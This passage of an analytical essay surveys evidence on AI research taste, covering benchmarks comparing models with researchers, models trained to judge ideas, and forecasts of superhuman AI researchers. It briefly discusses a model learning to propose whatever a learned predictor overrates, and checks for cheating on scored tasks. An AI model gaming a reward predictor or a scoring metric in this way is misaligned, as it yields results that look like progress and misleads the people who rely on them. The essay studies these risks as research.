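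*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* compared a model's predictions with human ones, which neither of these tests did. It used the 45 pairs of research ideas on which panels of five researchers did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The resulting system picked the better idea in 29 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 for the researchers. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. The researchers judged each pair within minutes, so the comparison only covers their quick intuitions.

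Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and the other leading models of the day did about as badly. The scoring was strict, though, because the team asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score only 25%.

Published ideas are a flawed test, because a model might learn to recognise what successful papers look like. The team checked for this in several ways, such as adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and accuracy did not drop much. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

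Training seems to matter more than size for this kind of question. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on past results, and it picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time. The much larger GPT-5, without that training, was right 61.1% of the time. *MLE-World* (2026) found a similar gap in predicting what a machine-learning program will print when it runs, including error messages. A trained model gave the correct answer for 77.9% of programs, compared with 41.1% for the best untrained model. Predicting crashes also saves compute, but it is closer to coding skill than to taste.

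To skip an experiment safely, a researcher also has to know when a prediction is reliable, and people may still be better at this than AI models. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of natural science experiments, models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts were right 80% of the time when they thought the result was predictable and 5% of the time when they thought it wasn't. The models couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy.

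### Taste or metric optimisation?

Every researcher in TasteVal has a number to improve. A fair objection is that the test therefore measures metric optimisation, which may have little to do with taste. In real research, somebody has to decide what to measure, and the available measures are often misleading. A stricter objection is that the most important discoveries change how people describe a problem, so no existing score can compare them with earlier work.

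Some of the test's own results support the objection. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature. It sorted them into four classes:

1. Tuned submissions follow a known recipe with adjusted settings.
2. Composed submissions combine known methods in a new way.
3. Modified submissions change the structure of a known method.
4. Invented submissions contain a part that doesn't exist in the literature.

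None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts. Better attempts relied less on tuning and more on new combinations. For every model before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 submissions was modified. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A budget of 40 hours on one chip may reward combining known methods, so we can't tell from these results whether AI systems are worse than people at inventing new ones.

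As a more direct check, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data behind it for four of the tasks, and told the models only that their work would get some score. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the scoring rule and would presumably have done worse without it.

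Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good measure is a part of taste that the main test leaves out, and Opus 5.0 seems better at it than Opus 4.5. If hiding the rule also halved Opus 5.5's multiplier, the multiplier would fall to about 1.1, roughly equal to that of experts who knew the rule.

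In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents scored much higher than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

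The objection is therefore right about the scope of the test, but the results still matter. The experts were trying to improve the same score and had the same chance to exploit it. When Jaffe and Sherburn checked for cheating, they found none in the final submissions of the leading models. Much of the work inside an AI company also has a usable score, such as how well a model predicts text. If most progress there is incremental, as Anthropic argues, a system that improves scores with half the compute could speed up a large part of the work even if it produced no original ideas.

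### Biases in both directions

Jaffe and Sherburn list other reasons their figures could be too high or too low. Their tasks are quick to score, have little noise and need only one chip, whereas the most important experiments at a leading company are larger and slower. The tasks also don't require working with other people or agents. These differences probably make 2.3 too high an estimate for real research, because models do best with fast, accurate feedback.

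Other features of the study probably make the estimate too low. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to adapt their setup to each model, and they spent about a thirtieth as much on the models as on the experts. A company could spend far more on each attempt.

Progress so far has come from tuning and combining known methods, so it may slow if further gains require new ideas. The trend would also overstate the growth of taste as a whole if skills the test doesn't measure improve more slowly. On the other hand, the test lets a researcher use only one chip at a time. AI systems might gain even more from many chips, since one model can plan and read many experiments at once.

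Companies may also not yet be training their models for taste directly, in which case the trend is only a by-product of general improvement. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that direct training is possible. They wanted to reward a model for proposing changes that improve other language models. Testing every proposal would have taken about 25,600 training runs of 45 hours each and cost more than $16 million, so they used a second model to predict each proposal's benefit from records of real experiments.

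The model could learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues regularly ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the real results to the predictor's records. Without these updates, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Training with the updates took a 27-billion-parameter model from proposing changes that did harm on average to outperforming OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6-sol. In tests on four families of conventional language models, which write text one token at a time, its average improvement was almost three times that of GPT-6-sol, which was given 300 experimental records to read. It won only 52% of their direct comparisons, so its advantage came from larger gains when it was right. This is one training project on small models, but it makes further improvement in AI research taste more plausible.

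### The next step in real research

Anthropic has compared people and models on research that had no fixed score. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn but the session later got back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

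Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results are less impressive than they look because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so Opus 4.5 did only about as well as choices that had already turned out badly.

Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This was mainly a check on whether the judge was biased towards the models' moves, and the result suggests that it didn't favour them regardless of quality. It also gives a rough idea of what would happen if Claude made all the decisions.

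Suppose each of the researchers' decisions is either a wrong turn, where Claude does better 64% of the time, or a strong move, where Claude does better 20% of the time. If one in ten is a wrong turn, Claude does better in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24%, of cases. Claude would do better more than half the time only if at least two-thirds of the decisions were wrong turns. So as of April 2026, Claude was probably still worse than Anthropic's researchers at choosing the next step in this kind of work.

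An AI system could still be useful as an adviser. A single wrong decision may waste days, and a researcher who already has doubts can ask for another suggestion. The benefit depends on whether the researcher can recognise the better suggestion before knowing how the session will end.

Opus 5.5 and the other models that beat the experts in October came out after this comparison, so the two results don't conflict. But models in everyday research still needed a good deal of help in mid-2026. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It didn't say how many interventions corrected the agent's judgement rather than ordinary coding problems. Models may be further behind in judging what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers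 about which of two safety proposals was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

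## Can AI systems judge which problems and ideas are worth pursuing?

AI systems seem considerably worse at choosing problems than at working on problems chosen for them. In tests up to late 2026, even leading models were mostly worse than experienced researchers at judging or proposing research ideas. These tests are less conclusive than TasteVal because nobody can directly score whether a problem was worth solving. Researchers have had to use proxies such as experts' opinions, citations or what other scientists went on to publish.

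### Picking the better of two ideas

In December 2025, Mahajan and colleagues made an early attempt to test this with TastyBench. They took 38 papers on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then read a summary of each paper's main idea and compared the papers two at a time. All three did badly. Gemini did better when it could read whole introductions and methods sections, and its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking. But introductions often reveal how well a method worked. Mahajan and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell whether researchers would have done better.

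TASTE, the August 2026 test by Baig and colleagues, includes a human comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three research proposals for each of 45 questions about AI safety, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four researchers, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

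Before these discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. The most common cause of disagreement, in 23% of cases, was that researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

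The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart, so these are fairly clear cases. Other researchers agreed with that person's preference about 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. On an ordinary pair, one experienced researcher could barely predict another's preference.

The human figure is also a rough estimate. The two proposals in a pair often had different reviewers, so Baig and colleagues compared scores drawn at random from people who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 rises to 62%. With so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance.

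Most of the other 18 models did no better than chance, partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. The table shows how often four of the models agreed with the researchers.

| Model | All pairs | Different questions, both shown | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
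| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

Only 18 pairs share a question, so the last two columns are imprecise. Still, some of the gap between models and researchers seems to come from this habit, which training might fix.

Baig and colleagues separately asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models could apparently identify a quality that the researchers liked, but gave it little or no weight in their own choices.

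### Choosing among their own experiments

Researchers more often have to choose among their own ideas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this by giving six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, ranked them and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold the model had set in advance. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. Other AI agents then ran all the experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. Running even the lowest-ranked experiments matters because normally nobody finds out what a rejected experiment would have shown.

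The models proposed 415 experiments. The auditors and two further AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. About two-thirds of the 415 built on the paper, a quarter checked its claims and 5% opened a new direction.

A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. If judgements and true values both follow bell curves, a correlation of about 0.44 between them would lead to picking the best of five options 38% of the time. That is close to the average economist's correlation of 0.4 in the forecasting study by DellaVigna and Pope.

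But the ranking itself may have added nothing. Models tended to write down their most obvious experiment first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they had written them. Their top-ranked experiment did only 3 percentage points better than the one they wrote first (95% interval from 8 points worse to 15 better). The order of writing may also reflect some judgement. However, the auditors tended to favour obvious experiments too, so a shared bias could explain part of the agreement. Top-ranked experiments were no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

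The models' forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual success rate. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and descriptions of the five experiments, did about as well. A model's own reading and literature search therefore didn't measurably help it predict its results.

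Counting successful forecasts or passed thresholds would also reward caution. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the papers. They set stricter thresholds and passed them in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, four agents found similar support for the same hypothesis, but only three passed, because they had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and the fourth had set it at 8.

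### Are the questions weak, or the methods?

Two studies from November 2026 seem to disagree about where AI systems are weak. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that models designed studies well but mostly failed to pick better questions than Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. In its test, SnyderBench, 19 models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 each read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which.

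The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, they preferred the designs of almost every new model to Snyder's. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, events that happen to affect some people or places and not others. But the graders usually thought Snyder's questions would teach them more.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The models had an advantage on study design, because some of Snyder's papers are decades old and the models could draw on everything political scientists have learned about it since. They were at a disadvantage on questions, because the papers were highly cited ones from a long career and the proposals were simply each model's 15 attempts.

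The human graders also did not consistently agree about the quality of questions. Hall and Myers suggest that questions may have no objective quality for a model to aim at, or that people value a question partly because a person chose it. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with a blind comparison, unless graders could guess the source. If the grades were pure noise, models would have won about half the comparisons, so their clear loss means that the graders, or at least the AI ones, shared some preference.

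Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, such as code generation, from six models that could search only papers published up to the end of 2025. They then measured how closely the proposals resembled papers that people published between January and August 2026, and how closely those papers resembled one another. On average, the proposals were 26% as similar to the human papers as those papers were to one another in the literature they cited, and 18% as similar in their ideas. The models matched human papers on the problem and the reasons for studying it much more often than on the method. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was turning a known problem into a concrete approach.

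The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model can design a good study without matching the published approach. Also, the six models tested in IdeaTaste were not the leading ones, whereas only the strongest recent models produced good designs in SnyderBench.

IdeaTaste's own data show that matching human ideas is a poor measure of merit. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings in a blind review. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level for ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14%, even though they might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training.

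The review is better evidence. Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers. On a 100-point scale, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. For expected success, the averages were 50 and 71. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst on expected success, at 47, so they probably weren't strong ideas that researchers had missed. But the reviewers thought 86% of the AI proposals came from an AI, compared with 39% of the papers, so bias against AI may have lowered the proposals' scores. Published papers also have an advantage in expected success, because researchers tend to drop projects that fail.

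A small trial gives some idea of how AI proposals compare with unfinished human ones. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Nobody running the selection knew about it. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

### Training models to judge ideas

Two teams have trained models on records of what researchers cite and publish. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A model with 30 billion parameters, given only titles and abstracts, picked the more-cited paper 69.7% of the time before training and 82.7% after. Guessing would score 25%, because the model had to pick the right paper in both orders of presentation.

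GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and in computer science it beat the trained model 87.5% to 83.5%. The models in TastyBench did much worse, probably because its 38 papers were all on one narrow topic. Telling a hit from an obscure paper in a broad field is easier than ranking similar papers.

Tong and colleagues also used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. Three AI models chose its ideas over the untrained version's about 81% of the time, and over those of leading models 54% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the project lacked the regular checks against real experiments that Lin and colleagues had needed.

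In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' decisions instead of citations. They grouped journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige. Their models read short pitches, with the methods and results removed, and predicted which tier of journal had published each article. In management research, they also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers and 11 leading AI models.

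| Judge of management research | Correct tier |
| --- | --- |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Average leading AI model | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The best-performing model in the four-tier task had only four billion parameters. However, it had been trained on 4,479 labelled examples, and part of its advantage came from learning where journals draw the line between tiers. Six of the 11 leading models never put an article in the bottom tier. When the task was only to pick the better of two pitches, a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, a gap of 7 points, compared with 16 in the four-tier task.

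### Merit or fashion?

These models have learned what appeals to a research community, which is partly merit and partly fashion. The judge trained on citations also predicted which of two conference submissions had higher review scores 88.5% of the time, and which of two papers got more attention online 86.3% of the time. Its skill can't be purely a sense of scientific merit if it carries over this well from citations to online attention. Nor is it just recognising famous names, since training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same professor and papers on similar topics.

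In one example, the model predicted that a training algorithm would outdo a method for generating data. Its stated reason was that algorithms stay useful while ways of preparing data change quickly. This is a sensible argument about usefulness as well as a forecast of popularity, and both raise citation counts.

Gong and colleagues tested how quickly what a model learns from past articles goes out of date. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, while the same kind of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles therefore lost about a third of the improvement over guessing, perhaps partly because it had fewer examples, but it still beat the editors' majority vote. Gong and colleagues conclude that the standard for the top tier had risen but that the underlying signal lasted. A lasting preference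 may still be only a convention, such as a liking for a certain style of theory.

The models' scores depended partly on how the pitches were written. When the team cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had apparently relied mostly on how the authors framed their work.

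Predicting popularity may not help an AI company much, even when popularity tracks merit, because its competitors are probably working on the popular ideas already. A company gains most from good ideas that others have overlooked. A judge trained on early citations would probably underrate an idea like multi-query attention, which looked unimportant at first.

### The problem of the yardstick

Measuring agreement with experts can't reveal taste much better than theirs. Suppose the researchers in TASTE are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If they agree with each other 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then agree with the labels 87% of the time, only 10 points more than another researcher would. If the researchers instead share their mistakes, the measure can rank a worse judge above a better one. For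 example, when every expert is wrong about the same 20% of pairs, a perfect judge scores 80% and an AI that has copied the experts' errors scores 100%.

Comparing proposals with later papers has a similar limit, and it also favours vague proposals. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models predict later work from the earlier literature in 624 cases. The older Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, which beat the newer Qwen3.5. The Qwen2.5 models made broader predictions, which are easier to fulfil, though Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much this contributed to their scores.

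Experimental results avoid both problems when there is a benchmark. Mule and colleagues could train a model to pick the better of two ideas because 724 public leaderboards showed which had scored higher. But a leaderboard can't show whether its benchmark was worth improving on. The value of a research direction may take years to emerge and depends on how hard people worked on it. Researchers rarely learn what would have come of the directions they rejected. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a lack of clear signals for training or testing this kind of judgement, and doesn't rate models' taste as high or low.

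A sound test would need people and AI systems to choose from the same proposals before anyone knew the results. Someone would then have to carry out all the proposals, including the rejected ones, with equal effort, and judges who didn't know who had chosen what would have to assess the results. Kanke's experiment does part of this, but it doesn't include people. Kanke suggests giving human researchers and AI agents the same fixed budget to divide among experiments and reallocate after the first results.

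The test would also have to be large. To have a good chance of distinguishing an AI that is right 80% of the time from researchers who are right 75% of the time, each side would need to judge about 1,100 independent pairs. Running two small projects per pair at $1,000 each would cost about $2.2 million, before paying the judges, and real research directions cost far more than $1,000 each.

A cheaper approach is to let agents work on a question that experts have already spent months on, and have those experts assess the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes such "shadow evaluations" and their drawbacks. The study covered only two papers, the experts knew that an AI had done the work, and they might have favoured their own approach.

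### What the gap means for taste as a whole

Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best expert attempts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, where the problem was fixed, but did no better than chance at predicting researchers' preferences in TASTE. Efficiency at experiments has risen quickly, while TASTE scores show no clear trend. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, and Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%. With 92 pairs, though, chance alone can move a score by ten points, so a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed. Baig and colleagues also didn't test Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models.

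A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. If the expert's 77% and the AI's 60% in TASTE represent accuracy on ordinary pairs, they correspond to correlations of 0.75 and 0.31 between judgement and true value. In the earlier illustration with 100 candidates, the expert's choice would typically be worth 6.5 times the median and the AI's 2.2 times. If the AI works 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert, and efficiency counts fully as progress, it achieves 2.2 × 2.3, or about 5, compared with the expert's 6.5. If the expert picks the problem and the AI does the experiments, they achieve about 15.

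This probably overstates the harm done by the AI's choices, because the researchers could hardly agree on pairs that Baig and colleagues hadn't filtered. But it shows why a compute multiplier of 2.3 for experiments doesn't establish the same multiplier for research taste as a whole.

For now, companies can avoid most of this loss by letting people choose the problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, whose agents beat human researchers on a fixed safety problem, argue that agents should take the well-specified problems so that people have more time for "the vaguer, riskier bets". This becomes harder as agents get faster. If agents finish ten times as many projects, people must choose problems ten times as often, give the agents much larger problems or let the agents make some of the choices. A superhuman AI researcher, by definition, doesn't need people to choose its problems, but none of these tests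 shows that an AI can yet do without that help.

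## Could AI taste rise far above that of the best human researchers?

In the AI Futures Model, an AI that matched the best human researcher would raise a company's taste about 3.4-fold. The fastest forecasts require a much larger increase. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AIs "at the limits of intelligence" could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people, measured by the resulting progress. On the model's scale, such an AI would be about 19 standard deviations above the median researcher, roughly twice as far above as a superintelligent AI researcher.

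Forecasts differ a lot depending on whether they include this possibility. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, leaves superhuman taste out of the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model therefore forecasts when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress will be afterwards. METR acknowledges that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

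### The case for a high ceiling

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that research taste has a heavy upper tail among people, with a few researchers far better than the rest, and they see no sign that taste levels off near the top. If they are right, it would be a strange coincidence for the best researcher alive today to also be the best one possible.

They guess how much better a human researcher could be using what they call a "hand-wavy version" of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that we should expect something to last about as long again as it already has. For example, we should expect a pyramid that has stood for millennia to stand for millennia more. By analogy, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues. They also imagine that with the population of 1,000 Earths, or a million, somebody would have much better taste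 than anyone alive now, perhaps ten times better.

AI systems needn't resemble people. Their designers can change the size of the "brain", its structure and how it learns, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think there are probably designs much more efficient than neural networks. They don't estimate how much such changes would add. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until it is too deep to stand and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

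The comparison with chess comes from a related argument about how far better algorithms can take AI. Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's top player, could study for billions of years and still not match the best chess engines. Chess shows that the best human isn't always near the limit, but we can't infer from it how far away the limit is in research. An engine can also play millions of practice games at almost no cost and learn from every result, which nobody can do with large training runs.

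| Gap | Gain in taste | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median to best researcher at a leading company | 3.25 | Survey of eight friends |
| Best researcher today to best possible human | About 10 | Analogy with Lindy's law and imagined populations |
| Best possible human to best possible AI | At least 100 | What remains of the guess of 1,000 |

Only the smallest of these gaps comes from data, and those data are weak. The largest has the least support.

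The forecasters' later scale provides a check on the thought experiment about many Earths. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers, and the best has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. With 1,000 Earths, the best of the million researchers would typically be only twice as good as today's best. With a million Earths, the best would typically be 3.4 times as good. A tenfold improvement would take more than 100 trillion Earths.

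In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the spread might be wider, with the best researchers having up to 33 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. If so, and if there are 100,000 such researchers, the best researcher from a million Earths would be about seven times as good as today's best, which is reasonably close to their guess. The tenfold figure therefore depends on the top of their range for human differences, and the evidence on scientists' careers suggested that even a threefold gap within a company was a little high.

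Lindy's law is weaker support still. It works for lifespans because we usually come across a thing at a random moment in its life, so the chance that its future will be at least k times as long as its past is 1/(1 + k). We have no similar reason to place today's best researcher at a random point between the median and the limit. If we applied the formula anyway, on a log scale, it would give about a 15% chance of a 1,000-fold improvement over the best researcher when measured from the median at a leading company, or about a one-in-three chance when measured from the worldwide median. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the rule only for the human limit, but even this generous extension leaves the 1,000-fold guess less likely than not.

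Other forecasters who expect rapid progress have guessed lower. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers six years' worth of AI progress, a million-fold increase in effective compute. Drawing on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, it suggests that the resulting AI researchers might exceed the top human expert by three times the gap between the top and median experts. If each gap is a factor of 3.7, they would be about 50 times as good as the best person, which is still an enormous advantage but only a twentieth of 1,000.

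### Far outside the measured range

In the AI Futures Model, the logarithm of taste rises in a straight line with the number of standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, but all the evidence for the shape of the curve comes from within about three standard deviations of it. The next table shows the effect of bending the line slightly into a quadratic curve while keeping the taste of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7.

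| Shape of the line | Taste at the 90th percentile | Taste 9.3 standard deviations above the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bends slightly upwards | 1.69 | 79 |
| Straight, as in the model | 1.72 | 51 |
| Bends downwards | 1.89 | 6.5, if it levels off at its peak |

If taste levelled off at 6.5, no AI could be even twice as good as the best human researcher. To rule this out, the forecasters would have to know whether a researcher at the 90th percentile is 1.7 or 1.9 times as good as the median one. They can't determine this from their survey of twelve people, which gave 1.01 or 0.95 for the curve's shape, depending on how many researchers the respondents had in mind. Those are the values used here for the upward and downward bends.

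A defender of the straight line can fairly answer that the downward bend is just as arbitrary, and that the curve could also bend upward. Chess also makes it doubtful that ability would level off just above the best human. But each further improvement can be worth less even as ability keeps growing. For example, a perfect chess player does no better than a very good one against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes.

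### Luck and the supply of ideas

Researchers need experiments because even good ones can't always predict the results. Some of that uncertainty comes from ignorance, which better judgement could reduce, but some comes from chance. Jaffe and Sherburn reran experiments and found that even a perfect predictor would have had about half the error of the best models.

Suppose half of the variation in the (log) value of experiments is impossible to foresee. Then the correlation between anyone's judgement and the true value can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. In the earlier illustration with 100 candidate experiments, a judge with that correlation typically gets 5.9 times the median gain, while a decent judge, with a correlation of 0.5, gets 3.5 times. The best possible judge is therefore 1.7 times as good as the decent one. If the value of experiments were fully foreseeable, the best possible judge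 would be about 3.5 times as good.

A judge also can't pick anything better than the best experiment in a fixed pool. Together these limits make it very unlikely that an AI could gain a factor of 1,000 just by choosing well among the ideas people already have. They don't limit how good an AI's own ideas could be, so people who think AI taste could rise far above human taste have to rely mainly on AI systems thinking of experiments that no person would have proposed.

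Whether such experiments exist depends partly on how much better AI software can get. GATE, a model of AI and the economy by the research group Epoch AI, assumes by default that software efficiency can rise at most 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this far too low and note that an older model by Tom Davidson allows a trillion-fold increase, or about 40 doublings. If the lower limit is right, superb taste would help an AI reach that limit sooner but not exceed it.

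### Taste is learned and goes out of date

The AI Futures Model treats taste as an ability that rises with effective compute. *You Can't Skip Exploration* argues that researchers acquire it by doing experiments and seeing what happens. Some of it, such as open-mindedness and the habit of planning for informative results, carries over between fields. The rest is specific to a field, so experts who change fields almost always have to spend time getting to know the new one.

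This kind of taste also goes out of date. As a field advances, old intuitions about what works apply less and less, and AI research advances quickly. To see why that matters, suppose an AI learns an amount g from each of X experiments a year, and a fraction d of its knowledge goes out of date each year. Its stock of useful knowledge, S, then levels off where the two balance:

S = gX / d

If better taste makes the field move ten times as fast with the same compute, d rises tenfold while X stays the same. The stock falls to a tenth of its former level unless the AI also learns ten times as much from each experiment. On this view, maintaining taste requires a constant supply of experiments, even though taste was supposed to make up for a shortage of them.

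An AI has several ways around the problem. It can learn from more experiments, since copies can share everything they see. If a human researcher closely follows one in a hundred of the company's experiments, an AI that studies all of them gets a hundred times the experience from the same experiment compute. It could also learn more from each result, or think for much longer before choosing the next experiment. The essay lists most of these advantages and concludes that it is unclear how far AI taste could rise.

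Studying everything the company has already done gives an AI a large boost, but only once. *Research is exploration*, a comment on the AI Futures Model, makes this point about textbooks and interviews with experts, and asks how quickly taste loses its value in a given field. The little evidence available suggests that taste doesn't lose all its value at once. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, records from other models gave Claude Opus 5 about three-quarters of the benefit it got from records of the same model. But those were all small language models, and moving to a completely different design would probably make old records much less useful.

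### Few quick answers to train on

Taste is harder to train than coding because the results are harder to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking an AI to predict an experiment's result, or showing it the state of the field six months ago and asking which breakthroughs came next. But they concede that it seems "really hard to get ground truth" for these tasks. They gave a 30% chance that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would require new scientific methods, which they thought would take human researchers 2 to 15 years to develop.

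Iyer writes in *Does AI speed up research?* that researchers can't "reinvent the tech tree" in a training environment. A model can practise the same coding problem thousands of times, but nobody can rerun ten years of AI research with different choices to see which were best.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that many coding tasks are also hard to grade, such as writing secure code that does what a scientist intended. Whatever method works for those tasks might also work for research. There is now some direct evidence for this view, because Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose better changes to language models, with regular checks against real experiments.

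Those checks matter more when an AI's taste is above the human range. An AI trained on experts' opinions would learn their mistakes too. To get far beyond the experts, it would need real results, which require compute and, for the largest questions, take months or years.

### The cap in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model caps research taste, and growth slows as taste approaches the cap. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, describes a final stage that ends with AI levelling off at "the limits of intelligence".

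The forecasters report that these limits slow progress somewhat but usually don't make much difference before superintelligence, so the cap is usually well above the range that matters for their forecasts. If taste levelled off at 6.5 times the median, as in the downward-bending curve, the model could never produce a superintelligent AI researcher, which needs taste about 51 times the median. The forecasters therefore mostly assume that AI taste can rise far above that of the best human researchers, and use the simulations to calculate how fast it would rise, not to test whether it can.

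### Easy and deep improvements

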